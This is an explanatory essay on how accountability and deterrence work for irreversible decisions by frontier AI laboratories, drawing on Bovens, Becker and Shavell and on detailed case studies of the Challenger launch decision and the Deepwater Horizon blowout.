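# Accountability after irreversible AI decisions: deterrence, records and their limits

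## What accountability can do once a decision cannot be undone

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify his conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum, or reviewing body, may be a court, a regulator, a legislature, an inquiry or an electorate. Answerability is the duty to explain. Sanctions are the consequences that may follow: damages, a fine, prison, dismissal, disqualification or loss of office.

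Accountability comes after the decision. That is usually not a serious problem, because a court can void a contract and a new government can repeal a law. An irreversible decision is one whose main effects no later decision can undo, however much money or effort is spent. Some decisions about artificial intelligence are irreversible, and frontier laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, make many of them. A common argument is that accountability for such decisions is worth having mainly as a deterrent, because people who expect a sanction decide differently. Whether that is right depends on how much accountability actually deters and what else it can do.

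### Three decisions and their reviewers

When a laboratory publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence prepared with advisers from more than 30 countries, treats such a release as irreversible. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual misusers, but anyone who has saved a copy can keep it, retrain it and pass it on. Retraining can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot make users install a corrected version. The company's leaders decide whether to release the weights. A court, a regulator or a legislative committee could examine that decision later, but the report points out that it is unclear who should be held responsible for the harm when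 somebody else has modified the model.

With a hosted model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers and users reach the model through an app or a programming interface. Here too the company decides, but it can correct the model for everybody at once or switch it off, and a regulator with the right powers could order it to do so. The deployment can therefore be reversed, but its effects may not be. If a user has already obtained instructions for making a pathogen, switching off the model does not take them back. Someone who stole the weights could also publish them against the company's will. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

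Pausing a training run, the long computation in which a model learns, cannot be fully reversed. Engineers can save the state of the run and resume it months later, but whatever the finished model would have done in those months is lost. If it would have sped up the search for a treatment, some patients have died who would have lived. Management normally makes this decision, though a government might impose it. The board, the shareholders or the voters can review it, but they will not hear from the patients, because nobody can tell which deaths the pause caused.

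### What irreversibility takes away

Accountability can correct a decision, compensate the people it harmed, deter future bad decisions, teach lessons, condemn what was done, and remove the decision-maker. Irreversibility by definition rules out correction, at least of the main effects, but it limits the other functions much less.

People can be compensated for harms that cannot be undone, such as the loss of a leg. But someone must be alive to receive the money and someone else must be able to pay it, so the size of the harm matters more than its permanence. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that catastrophic AI harms would exceed what any single state could remedy. Tran looks for models in the schemes that pool money, often with state backing, for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries, but sees rivalry between states as a serious obstacle to a similar scheme for AI.

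People can learn from an irreversible decision only if they can apply the lesson to a later one, and irreversible decisions usually come in series. Meta published a string of Llama models, Alibaba a string of Qwen models, and OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025 after a gap of six years. No inquiry can recall these models, but it can still establish whether the tests before one release predicted what users did after it, and the people deciding on the next release can use the answer. A record of the whole series is particularly useful given Bengio and colleagues' warning that each release may add an acceptably small risk to what existing models already pose, while the additions compound into a large one.

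The public can condemn a decision even when it cannot be undone. Bovens describes hearings after disasters as a kind of catharsis, in which victims voice their grievances, the people responsible explain or excuse themselves, and a bad period can come to an end. Removing someone from office protects against their future decisions, and it works even on people who have no money to lose.

The argument for ranking deterrence first is that, unlike most effects of accountability, it occurs before the decision. Nothing done later can restore what an irreversible decision destroyed, so a review can do good in that case only by influencing the choice beforehand. It can do that only if the decider expects to be reviewed. Bovens notes that many officials anticipate a bad verdict and adjust their policies to avoid it.

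This proves less than it seems to. It shows that expectation is the only route from the review back to the decision, and leaves open how much influence travels along it. It also takes decisions one at a time, when a laboratory that has published one model may have another ready within months. And expectation covers more than fear of a sanction: an executive who knows that she will have to explain a release to a hostile committee may look harder at the test results even if the committee cannot fine her. (Bovens insists that the possibility of consequences is part of accountability, since without it an official is merely supplying information. His consequences are broad, however, and include the discomfort of giving the account in front of television cameras.)

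### Reasons to punish that do not depend on deterrence

Retributivists would reject the ranking. They hold that a person who has done serious wrong deserves punishment, and that punishing him is right whether or not it prevents anything. Kant argued that even a people about to dissolve its society and scatter across the world should first execute the last murderer in its prison, though no society would remain to benefit. Retributivists therefore have no difficulty explaining why someone should be punished for a harm that cannot be undone.

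Punishing people because they deserve it raises the question of whom to punish. What people deserve depends on what they knew and intended when they made the decision. An executive who released a model after careful tests and honest advice may deserve no punishment even if the result is terrible, while one who hid a warning may deserve a good deal even if no harm follows. The guilty person is also hard to find inside a company, because many people shape a decision and some of them have left before anything goes wrong. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A reviewing body can hold the organisation liable as a whole, blame whoever is at the top, blame every member, or apportion blame by what each person did. Bovens thinks the last option is morally by far the most adequate, but it also requires the most evidence.

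Expressive theories of punishment, which the philosopher Joel Feinberg did much to establish, begin with the difference between a fine and a tax. The two may cost the same, but a community uses a fine to condemn what the offender did and to acknowledge that the victims were wronged. It can still do this when a decision cannot be undone. Condemnation also matters in practice, because if a company pays after a disaster and nobody declares that it did wrong, other companies may come to treat the payment as the price of the activity.

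In *Crime and Punishment* (1974), the economist Gary Becker proposes minimising society's total loss from offences and from the effort of catching and punishing offenders. He claims that vengeance, deterrence, compensation and rehabilitation are all special cases of this criterion. A retributivist would reply that what an offender deserves is not a loss to minimise, and Becker's model does not seem able to settle that disagreement.

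Bovens gives accountability three main purposes: letting citizens control the people to whom they have delegated power, checking the concentration and abuse of power, and making organisations learn. Punishment for its own sake is not one of them. Deterrence has a place in the second, constitutional purpose, where Bovens asks whether the sanctions are strong enough to prevent abuse. The other two, democratic control and learning, could justify a review even if it deterred nobody.

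Bovens wrote about public bodies, and democratic control, one of the purposes he gives for accountability, applies poorly to frontier laboratories. Voters delegate power to legislators, who delegate it to ministers, but no voter delegated power to a laboratory's board, and elections affect the company only through the laws that the winners pass. The constitutional concern applies better because it is about power in general. The purposes can also conflict. Bovens warns that too much emphasis on integrity and controlling corruption can leave an organisation absorbed in procedure and less able to reflect on what it does.

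When a decision is one of many, learning and removal may well matter more than deterrence, because they affect every later decision. The case for putting deterrence first is strongest when a single decision could end the series, leaving no later decisions to improve.

### The size of the threat

Becker assumes that a person offends if the expected utility of doing so exceeds what he could get by using his time and resources in other ways. Raising either the chance of conviction or the punishment lowers the expected utility of the offence. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, applies similar reasoning to accidents and adds that nobody can pay more than he owns. Combining the two, with one further factor for decisions that could damage the reviewing bodies themselves, gives:

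Expected sanction = *p* × *r* × *q* × *S*, where *S* cannot exceed *A*

Here *p* is the chance that the decision causes the harm, *r* the chance that a reviewing body able to act still exists afterwards, *q* the chance that this body finds and punishes the decider, *S* the sanction in money, and *A* the decider's assets. The expected harm is *p* × *H*, where *H* is the size of the harm. The deterrence gap is the expected harm minus the expected sanction. A decider who cares only about gains and sanctions goes ahead whenever the gain exceeds the expected sanction, however large the deterrence gap is.

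In an invented example, a company with assets of $200 billion is considering a release that has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of harm. Let *r* be 0.8 and *q* be 0.5. The expected harm is 0.01 × $2 trillion, or $20 billion. The expected sanction is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.5 × $200 billion, or $0.8 billion. The company proceeds if it stands to gain $5 billion, although the expected harm is four times that gain.

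The deterrence gap in this example is $19.2 billion, and weak enforcement explains little of it. If *r* and *q* were both 1, so that punishment was certain to follow the harm, the expected sanction would rise only to $2 billion, still less than half of the gain. With the original values, the company would hold back only if it put the chance of disaster above 6.25%, and at that probability the expected harm is $125 billion.

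The factor *r* weakens the claim that deterrence comes first. That claim was strongest for decisions that could end the series, but a working court is least likely to exist after those decisions. If *r* is 0.1, the expected sanction falls to $100 million. Deciders who outgrew their reviewers would have the same effect, even without a physical catastrophe.

The model leaves out one reason for executives to be cautious, which is that they could die in a disaster they caused. This is a real restraint, but it doesn't come from accountability, and an executive who weighs only her own safety still ignores the risk to everyone else.

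### Owing more than one owns

Most of the gap in the example comes from the ceiling on *S*. A party that cannot pay the damages it owes is judgment-proof, and liability beyond its assets has no effect on its choices. In Shavell's illustration, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes him liable for $30,000. An electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and may then spend too little on running it safely. A judgment-proof party engages in dangerous activity too readily and takes too little care while doing so. Shavell separates these two distortions because a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

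How much less care a company takes depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so taking care only makes a payment less likely. Under a negligence rule, a party that took due care pays nothing. Suppose that in the invented example, with *r* and *q* at 1, spending $1.5 billion on safeguards would halve the chance of disaster to 0.5%. The safeguards are worth buying because they cut the expected harm by $10 billion. Under strict liability they save the company only $1 billion in expected payments, so it doesn't buy them. Under negligence they save it the whole $2 billion, so it does. Negligence has this advantage only if a court can tell what due care would have been, which is hard with a new technology. Negligence also doesn't discourage the activity itself, since a careful company pays nothing for the harm that remains.

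Shavell finds a drawback in each possible remedy. The state could compel companies to insure against the full harm, which they have little reason to do voluntarily, since the man with $30,000 would spend seven-tenths of his premium on losses he would never have to bear. Compulsory insurance corrects the decision whether to engage in the activity, because the premium reflects the expected harm. But if the insurer cannot observe how careful the company is, full cover removes the company's reason to take care. Minimum asset requirements exclude some firms that could pay for the expected harm of their activity but not for the worst case. Shavell (2005) later modelled asset and insurance requirements for individuals, and expected many of the conclusions, though not all, to carry over to firms. Safety regulation depends on what the regulator knows. Prison can deter people who have no more money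 to lose, but at a high cost to society. A more recent idea is to charge companies damages for near misses, which they would pay while still solvent.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

So far *q* has been a fixed number, but it also depends on what the reviewing body will want to do when the time comes. Suppose a government announces a heavy punishment, and a company goes ahead anyway and causes the harm. The decision that the punishment was meant to prevent has already been made, and punishing the company now would use resources without restoring anything. A government that considers only future consequences therefore has a reason not to punish. The company can work this out in advance, so the threat may never have been believable, which is known as the commitment problem. If the company in the example puts *q* at 0.1 instead of 0.5, the expected sanction drops to $160 million.

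Becker's treatment of costs shows which sanctions are hardest to threaten believably. A fine transfers money from the offender to somebody else, and the only loss is the expense of collecting it. Imprisonment takes away the offender's liberty and makes everyone else pay for guards and buildings. Fines should therefore be easier to threaten believably, but they are limited by what the offender owns. Prison avoids that limit but is expensive to carry out. Even a fine may be unwelcome if it would bankrupt a company whose systems hospitals and ministries use, or whose engineers the government needs for the repair work.

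A government that expects similar decisions in the future has a reason to punish this one, so that the next company takes the threat of punishment seriously. Prosecutors and judges who are independent of the government need not ask whether punishment still serves a purpose. A public that wants wrongdoers punished for its own sake will insist on punishment even when the government sees no further benefit in it, and a company that knows this has more to fear. Deterrence may therefore depend on people who want punishment for other reasons. If no similar decision can follow, the government no longer has a future company to deter.

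### Certainty against severity

Doubling either *q* or *S* in the formula doubles the expected sanction. Becker concluded from this that, if offenders are indifferent to risk, a government can save money by catching fewer of them and punishing those few more harshly, because catching offenders is expensive. This does not work against a judgment-proof company, whose sanction is already at its maximum, so the government can only raise the chance of punishment.

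Research on crime points the same way. In *Deterrence*, a review of the evidence, Daniel Nagin concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters crime, not the severity of what follows. This refines the old view that certain punishment deters better than severe punishment. The US National Institute of Justice gives policymakers the same message in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), but that summary draws on an earlier essay by Nagin and so adds little independent support. Becker could accommodate the finding only by supposing that offenders like risk, because only then, on his model, does a rise in the chance of conviction deter them more than an equal percentage rise in the punishment.

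It is unclear how far this applies to boardroom decisions. A laboratory that publishes weights does so under its own name, so nobody has to catch it, but it is uncertain whether a reviewing body could later prove what the deciders knew. The evidence on companies is also thinner. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 80 effect sizes from 58 studies of corporate crime, covering laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and combinations of these. Among the strategies that governments used singly, only regulatory policy had a statistically significant deterrent effect on companies, and its results varied from study to study. Schell-Busey and colleagues also complain that researchers do not define corporate crime clearly or consistently, so it is hard to tell whether punitive sanctions fail to deter companies or the studies were too mixed to show an effect.

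## Challenger: a full inquiry and almost no punishment

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by former secretary of state William Rogers, questioned the managers and engineers who had argued the night before about whether to launch, and published its report that June. Investigators have seldom examined an irreversible decision so closely, but the people who made it faced very little punishment. The case therefore helps to separate the effects of an inquiry from those of sanctions.

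### How the seals became an acceptable risk

Morton Thiokol, a contractor with a plant in Utah, built the solid-fuel motors for the shuttle's two boosters. Each motor consisted of four steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. The primary ring was supposed to hold back the hot gas and the secondary ring was a backup, though nobody expected the gas to reach either one.

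The Rogers Commission traced the problem back to a 1977 test in which the joint opened slightly under pressure instead of closing, so that the secondary ring might not seal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the contract, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol disagreed, and the design stayed. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. A year later Marshall reclassified the joint as one that had no dependable backup and could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew if it failed. NASA headquarters then waived its requirement for a backup.

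Engineers had meanwhile calculated by 1984 that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in the laboratory. NASA and Thiokol treated the difference, about 5%, as a safety margin. On a flight in April 1985, a primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint, which required the problem to be resolved or justified before each flight. He then waived it for the next six flights. The senior officials responsible for launches did not know about the constraint.

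Cold made the problem worse because it stiffened the rubber. After a launch in January 1985 with the joints at 53°F, the coldest until then, engineers found jet-black soot beyond a primary ring. Thiokol then tested how quickly a compressed ring sprang back when the metal around it moved away. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes. In July the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice-president, Robert Lund, that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a task force in August, but in October Robert Ebeling, one of its managers, began a report with the word "HELP!" and complained of constant delays.

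### The evening of 27 January

The forecast temperature for the launch was about 26°F. Ebeling gathered the engineers in Utah, and Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, asked for a teleconference with Marshall. During a first call at 5:45 p.m., Marshall's Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol was asking for a delay. He suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed looking into, and he decided not to alert Aldrich.

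The main call began at 8:45 p.m. Boisjoly and his colleagues presented their evidence, and Lund recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, for his recommendation, and Kilminster stood by the engineers. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the shuttle might not fly until April under such a rule. Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line.

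Thiokol's private caucus lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again with a sketch and photographs of the soot, and stopped when they saw they were getting nowhere. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. He told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, then agreed to recommend the launch. According to Boisjoly, no engineer had spoken in favour of it.

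Kilminster read out the new recommendation at about 11 p.m. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke up. Hardy wanted the recommendation in writing, so Kilminster signed a one-page telefax and sent it to Kennedy and Marshall. In Florida, McDonald kept arguing. He told the NASA managers that if something went wrong, he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved the launch.

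Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich before midnight to discuss ice and the rough seas facing the booster recovery ships, but did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore, the launch director and the head of the Kennedy centre all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known.

### What was on paper

Some of this was in writing before the launch: the engineers' memos, the charts for the teleconference (a few of them handwritten), and Kilminster's telefax. Kilminster had certified the boosters as ready on 9 January, and he and Mulloy had endorsed the certificate on 15 January. The Commission found several inches of readiness papers for the flight, with no mention of the O-ring problem in any of them. Marshall's problem-tracking system listed the problem as closed five days before the launch. Mulloy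 called that entry an error, but Thiokol had asked for the closure while its task force was still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, told the Commission he did it because he was asked to.

Investigators had to reconstruct Thiokol's reversal from testimony, because the company had muted the line during its caucus. They might have missed the dispute if McDonald had not told the Commission about the teleconference, as the aviation consultancy Aerossurance recounts in *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Witnesses disagreed about what they had heard on the first call, and Mulloy conceded only that he might have used some of the words about April.

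The telefax gave Thiokol's conclusion but omitted that the company's engineers still opposed the launch. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, saw it at about 5 a.m. and took it as assurance that the temperature would not matter. He later said he would have objected if he had known how many engineers were against flying. He would have learned this from a decision record that had to include objections.

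### The sanctions

Thiokol's main penalty was a reduction in its fee, the profit that NASA paid on top of costs. *Changes to the Solid Rocket Motor Contract* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, describes the settlement. In February 1987 Thiokol agreed to give up $10 million, on condition that NASA did not formally conclude that the company was responsible for the accident. Thiokol also agreed to redesign the joints and do the rest of the recovery work without profit, while NASA reimbursed the estimated cost of $505.1 million. At the rate of about 6.2% that NASA paid on other work at the time, the forgone profit comes to roughly $31 million. The revised contract, signed in May 1988, also included new work that did earn a fee, so the maximum fee rose from $84.4 million to $86 million.

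NASA had considered making Thiokol replace the lost boosters and even the orbiter at the company's expense. NASA settled because it might have lost in court and a long case could have held up the space programme. Thiokol could have argued that NASA had accepted the design of the joint, or that NASA had used negotiations over another contract to pressure the company into recommending launch. NASA also faced the commitment problem, because the company it would have had to punish was the only supplier of the motors it needed.

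Four of the seven families settled in December 1986. Their annuities cost $7.735 million, of which Thiokol paid 60% and the government 40%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Thiokol Split Settlement for Challenger* (1988). Thiokol settled with Ronald McNair's family in May 1987, on terms that the court sealed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987), and with Judith Resnik's family in February 1988. The pilot Michael Smith's widow filed a $1.5 billion lawsuit. Only two of the families had the right to sue the government, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988), because the Justice Department held that survivors of military and federal employees who died on duty could not. This largely protected NASA from the families' claims.

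Lucas and Mulloy retired in 1986. At Thiokol, Mason took early retirement and the company moved Kilminster and Lund to other posts. It is hard to tell how far these departures were sanctions, since a retirement can be forced or chosen. Prosecutors charged nobody. In 1989 NASA chose Lockheed to build a new booster motor, and Thiokol might have lost its business as a result, but Congress cancelled the project in 1993. SpaceRef's *NASA Extends Reusable Solid Rocket Motor Contracts with ATK Thiokol* reports that Thiokol's successor kept supplying shuttle motors under a $2.4 billion contract, which NASA later extended to May 2007.

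The engineers who had objected also suffered professionally. After McDonald testified, Thiokol took away his responsibilities. It restored them and put him in charge of redesigning the joints only after members of Congress had threatened its contracts. Boisjoly was shunned at work, went on leave within months and never returned. He sued Thiokol, and a federal court dismissed the case in 1988. An engineer at another contractor could reasonably have concluded that testifying candidly to an inquiry was riskier than approving a bad launch.

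### Did the managers know they were gambling?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research on the accident expecting to find misconduct, as Aerossurance notes. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she concluded that the managers had followed the rules as they understood them. She called the process the normalisation of deviance, and each step in it seemed reasonable to the people taking it. When a ring first came back damaged, engineers analysed the damage, found a margin of safety and classified the risk as acceptable. They then compared the next damaged ring with the previous one instead of with the original design, which had allowed for no damage.

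The waivers fit this account, since Mulloy had the authority to grant them. He told the Commission that he had not informed Aldrich because no launch rule covered the temperature of the joints and he believed that his own level of management had resolved the matter. The engineers' case also fell short of the standard of proof that the group was used to. Boisjoly could not quantify his concern, and soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. The managers looked only at flights on which rings had suffered damage, and those flights showed no clear pattern. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had compared them with the undamaged flights. When the Commission did, it found an obvious pattern, with heat or gas affecting the rings on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below.

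If Vaughan is right, a heavier punishment would have done little to deter the launch. The punishment people expect depends on how likely they think a disaster is. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle as low as 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Suppose the law had guaranteed ten years in prison for anyone who approved a fatal launch. At odds of 1 in 100, the expected sentence is about 36 days. At 1 in 100,000, it is less than an hour, and doubling the sentence would add less than another hour. The threat has the least effect on the people who most underestimate the danger. McDonald's remark about a board of inquiry is consistent with this. He already thought the launch was dangerous, and the prospect of having to explain himself troubled him, but it did not sway Mulloy or Reinartz.

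The Commission judged the managers more harshly. According to Marshall's official history, *Power to Explore*, the Commission held that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous. It found that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, and against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. NASA was under pressure too. It was planning 24 flights a year by 1990, although the Commission found that the nine flights of 1985 had already strained the system. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which ran its own investigation, also blamed the drive to reach that rate.

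Thiokol's incentives support this reading. Its work for NASA brought in an estimated $300 million to $400 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Thiokol in Contract Talks at Time of Blast*. The contract allowed NASA to cut the fee by $10 million if a faulty motor destroyed a shuttle, but even at odds of 1 in 100, the expected penalty was only $100,000. Earlier damage to the seals had cost Thiokol nothing. A 442-page study reported by the Los Angeles Times (1986) found that NASA had never penalised the company for booster anomalies, and that Thiokol remained eligible for about $75 million in incentive fees. A larger penalty, or one for the earlier damage, might have given Thiokol's managers a reason to side with their engineers.

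Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than it explains the caucus. The Commission also saw the gradual acceptance of risk, and quoted Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, in which every safe flight seemed to justify lower standards for the next. But in the caucus, the four Thiokol managers took half an hour to reverse a clear recommendation from their own engineers, without any new test of the seals in the cold. Even then, they may not have thought they were gambling. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to prove it was ready to fly. That evening he found himself trying to prove that the motor would fail, and he did not recognise the change until days later.

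Punishment could still have been useful earlier, if aimed at failures to investigate. An engineer can fear being punished for closing an unsolved problem without believing a disaster is likely. But someone outside the group would have had to set the standard, because the group thought it was meeting its own.

### Columbia and the lessons that did not last

NASA learned the technical lesson well. The redesigned joints never caused another accident, and the next 87 missions returned safely. NASA also lowered its planned maximum from 24 flights a year to 16, as GAO later reported, and strengthened its safety organisation after the Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

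On 1 February 2003, *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had hit the left wing during launch. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to regard the damage as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that several of the conditions behind the *Challenger* accident had returned: too little concern about departures from expected performance, a silent safety programme, and schedule pressure. Engineers again had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

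Vaughan helped the Board write its comparison of the two accidents, so its agreement with her is not independent confirmation. But the accidents are similar even without her interpretation, because in both cases NASA had grown used to damage that its own design rules did not allow. *Columbia* also does not show whether harsher punishment in 1986 would have made the lessons last, because NASA never tried it. The managers in 2003 sincerely thought that foam could not bring down a shuttle, so the threat of prison would have deterred them as little as it would have deterred Mulloy.

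## Deepwater Horizon: very large payments by companies, little punishment of individuals

Morton Thiokol's main penalty for *Challenger* was $10 million, while BP estimated in 2016 that the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster had cost it $61.6 billion before tax. If large payments make companies careful, the effect should be visible in this case.

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, off Louisiana, and exploded on the *Deepwater Horizon*, the rig that had drilled the well. Eleven men died, and the rig sank two days later. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

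### The choices before the blowout

BP held the lease and designed the well. Transocean supplied the rig and its crew, and Halliburton supplied the cement. Two BP employees on board, the well site leaders, supervised the work and could telephone BP's engineers in Houston. Two documents describe their decisions in detail. *The Macondo Well and the Blowout* is a chapter of the report that President Obama requested from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. Judge Carl Barbier of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana wrote *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014) after a two-month trial.

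The crew had finished drilling and was preparing the well for a smaller, cheaper rig. Heavy drilling mud had held the oil and gas down until then. The crew had to replace much of the mud with seawater, which weighs about 40% less, so cement at the bottom of the well would have to hold the pressure instead. The rock there was fragile and had cracked under the weight of the mud on 9 April. To avoid cracking it again, BP had the cement pumped slowly and in a small volume. Its engineers knew this left little margin for error.

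Devices called centralisers keep the steel casing in the middle of the hole, so that cement flows evenly around it. Halliburton's engineer, Jesse Gagliano, warned BP that his computer model predicted gaps in the cement if BP used only six. Gregory Walz of BP had 15 more flown out. John Guide, who led BP's well team, objected that they were the wrong type and would take ten hours to install, and BP used six. Brett Cocales, a BP engineer, wrote in an email, "who cares, it's done, end of story, will probably be fine". Barbier found that the missing centralisers had not caused the cement to fail, but that BP had knowingly accepted the risk.

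Halliburton had lightened the cement with nitrogen bubbles, and most of its tests showed the mixture was unstable. Halliburton did not give BP all the results, and BP went ahead without a successful test. The National Commission thought the mixture was probably unstable. Barbier agreed, but concluded that the cement failed because it had flowed through a breach in the casing to the wrong place.

On the morning of 20 April, BP sent home a team from the oilfield company Schlumberger that had been waiting to run a cement bond log, an acoustic test of the cement that would have taken 10 to 12 hours. Walz put its cost at about $128,000, plus $400,000 for Schlumberger's time. BP's team skipped the log because the rock had absorbed no fluid during the cementing. Barbier found that BP mainly wanted to save time and money, and that the log would have revealed the misplaced cement.

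That left the negative pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure in the well to what it will be once the mud is gone, then watches for leaks. The crew began at about 5 p.m. by bleeding the pressure in the drill pipe down to zero, but it kept coming back, finally to 1,400 pounds per square inch. Donald Vidrine, one of the well site leaders, had the crew watch a second pipe, the kill line, and nothing flowed from it for 30 minutes. Both pipes led to the same place, so their pressures should have matched. Vidrine and the other well site leader, Robert Kaluza, still declared the test a success just before 8 p.m., and the Transocean crew agreed. They attributed the 1,400 pounds to a "bladder effect", which no witness at the trial accepted as a reason to pass the test. The National Academies also traced the disaster to the decision to go ahead despite the test results.

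The kill line was probably blocked. BP had separated the mud from the seawater with a thick fluid left over from plugging cracks in the rock. BP believed it could dump the fluid overboard once the fluid had been through the well, which would save the cost of disposing of it on shore.

At 8:52 p.m. Vidrine spoke by phone with Mark Hafle, BP's senior drilling engineer in Houston. Hafle told him that a properly arranged test could not show pressure in the drill pipe and none in the kill line. Vidrine said he was satisfied, and neither man stopped the work. When they hung up, they had 36 minutes before gas would pass the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that could have closed the well. Vidrine ordered the pumps back on at 9:14. The Transocean crew noticed an odd pressure reading at about 9:30 but did not try to close the well until about 9:41, and the first explosion came at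 9:49. An automatic device should then have sealed the well, but Transocean had maintained it badly.

Transocean had had a similar incident four months earlier, when gas escaped up a well under one of its North Sea rigs after the crew had judged a negative pressure test successful. The crew closed the well in time, but the incident still cost more than £5 million. Transocean sent an advisory to some of its North Sea rigs on 14 April 2010, but by its own account the *Deepwater Horizon* crew never received it.

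### Did anyone knowingly choose money over safety?

The National Commission listed nine decisions that had increased the risk when safer alternatives were available. Seven of them saved time, but the Commission could not say whether anybody had consciously taken a greater risk because it was cheaper. Barbier went further and called three decisions profit-driven: skipping the log, using the leftover fluid, and drilling the last 100 feet with little or no safety margin. Although he was still inferring motives, his judgement was better informed, because he had sworn testimony and the companies' internal emails, while the Commission had no power to subpoena evidence.

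The handling of the telephone call shows that liability can both suppress evidence and bring it out. Hafle described the call to BP's investigators in July 2010, but their report said they had found no evidence that anyone on the rig had consulted outsiders about the pressure. The Commission also believed that the well site leaders had consulted nobody on shore. Barbier concluded that BP's investigators had left the call out to avoid further blame. The lawsuit brought the investigators' interview notes before a court.

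### What the companies paid

| Payer | Amount or sanction | Date | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | $4 billion | Agreed November 2012, imposed January 2013 | Guilty plea to 14 criminal counts |
| BP | $525 million | November 2012 | Settlement of securities claims |
| BP | No new federal contracts | November 2012 to March 2014 | Suspension by the Environmental Protection Agency |
| BP | Higher maximum penalty per barrel | September 2014 | Finding of gross negligence and wilful misconduct under the Clean Water Act |
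| BP | Up to $20.8 billion, including a $5.5 billion Clean Water Act penalty | Agreed July 2015, approved April 2016 | Civil settlement with the federal government, five states and local governments |
| Transocean | $1.4 billion | January 2013 | $400 million for a criminal plea and $1 billion in civil penalties, both under the Clean Water Act |
| Transocean | About $212 million | May 2015 | Settlement of private claims, mainly for punitive damages |
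| Halliburton | $200,000 | September 2013 | Guilty plea to destroying evidence |
| Halliburton | $1.1 billion | September 2014 | Settlement with civil plaintiffs |
| BP, all costs | $61.6 billion before tax | BP's estimate of July 2016 | Clean-up, compensation, fines and penalties together |

BP admitted manslaughter, environmental crimes and obstruction of Congress (U.S. Department of Justice, *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Agrees to Plead Guilty to Felony Manslaughter*). The court accepted its guilty plea and sentenced the company in January 2013 (U.S. Department of Justice, *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*). Only about $1.25 billion of the $4 billion BP agreed to pay was a criminal fine, and most of the rest went to environmental restoration (JURIST, *Holder announces record $4.5 billion settlement with BP over Gulf oil spill*, 2012). BP said it could spread the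 $4 billion over five years (eNewsPF, *Highlights of Resolution*, 2012).

The Clean Water Act allowed a penalty of up to $1,100 for every barrel spilled, or $4,300 if gross negligence or wilful misconduct had caused the spill. Barbier found both, because Vidrine and Hafle had acted recklessly and the Act did not require the involvement of a senior manager. He put 67% of the fault on BP, 30% on Transocean and 3% on Halliburton. The ABA Journal's *BP grossly negligent in Gulf oil spill, federal judge rules* put the possible penalties at $18 billion. BP asked Barbier to amend his findings or hold a new trial, and he refused in November 2014 (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2015). The court's 2015 ruling put the size of the spill at 3.19 million barrels, which lowered the maximum penalty to $13.7 billion, of which BP eventually paid 40%.

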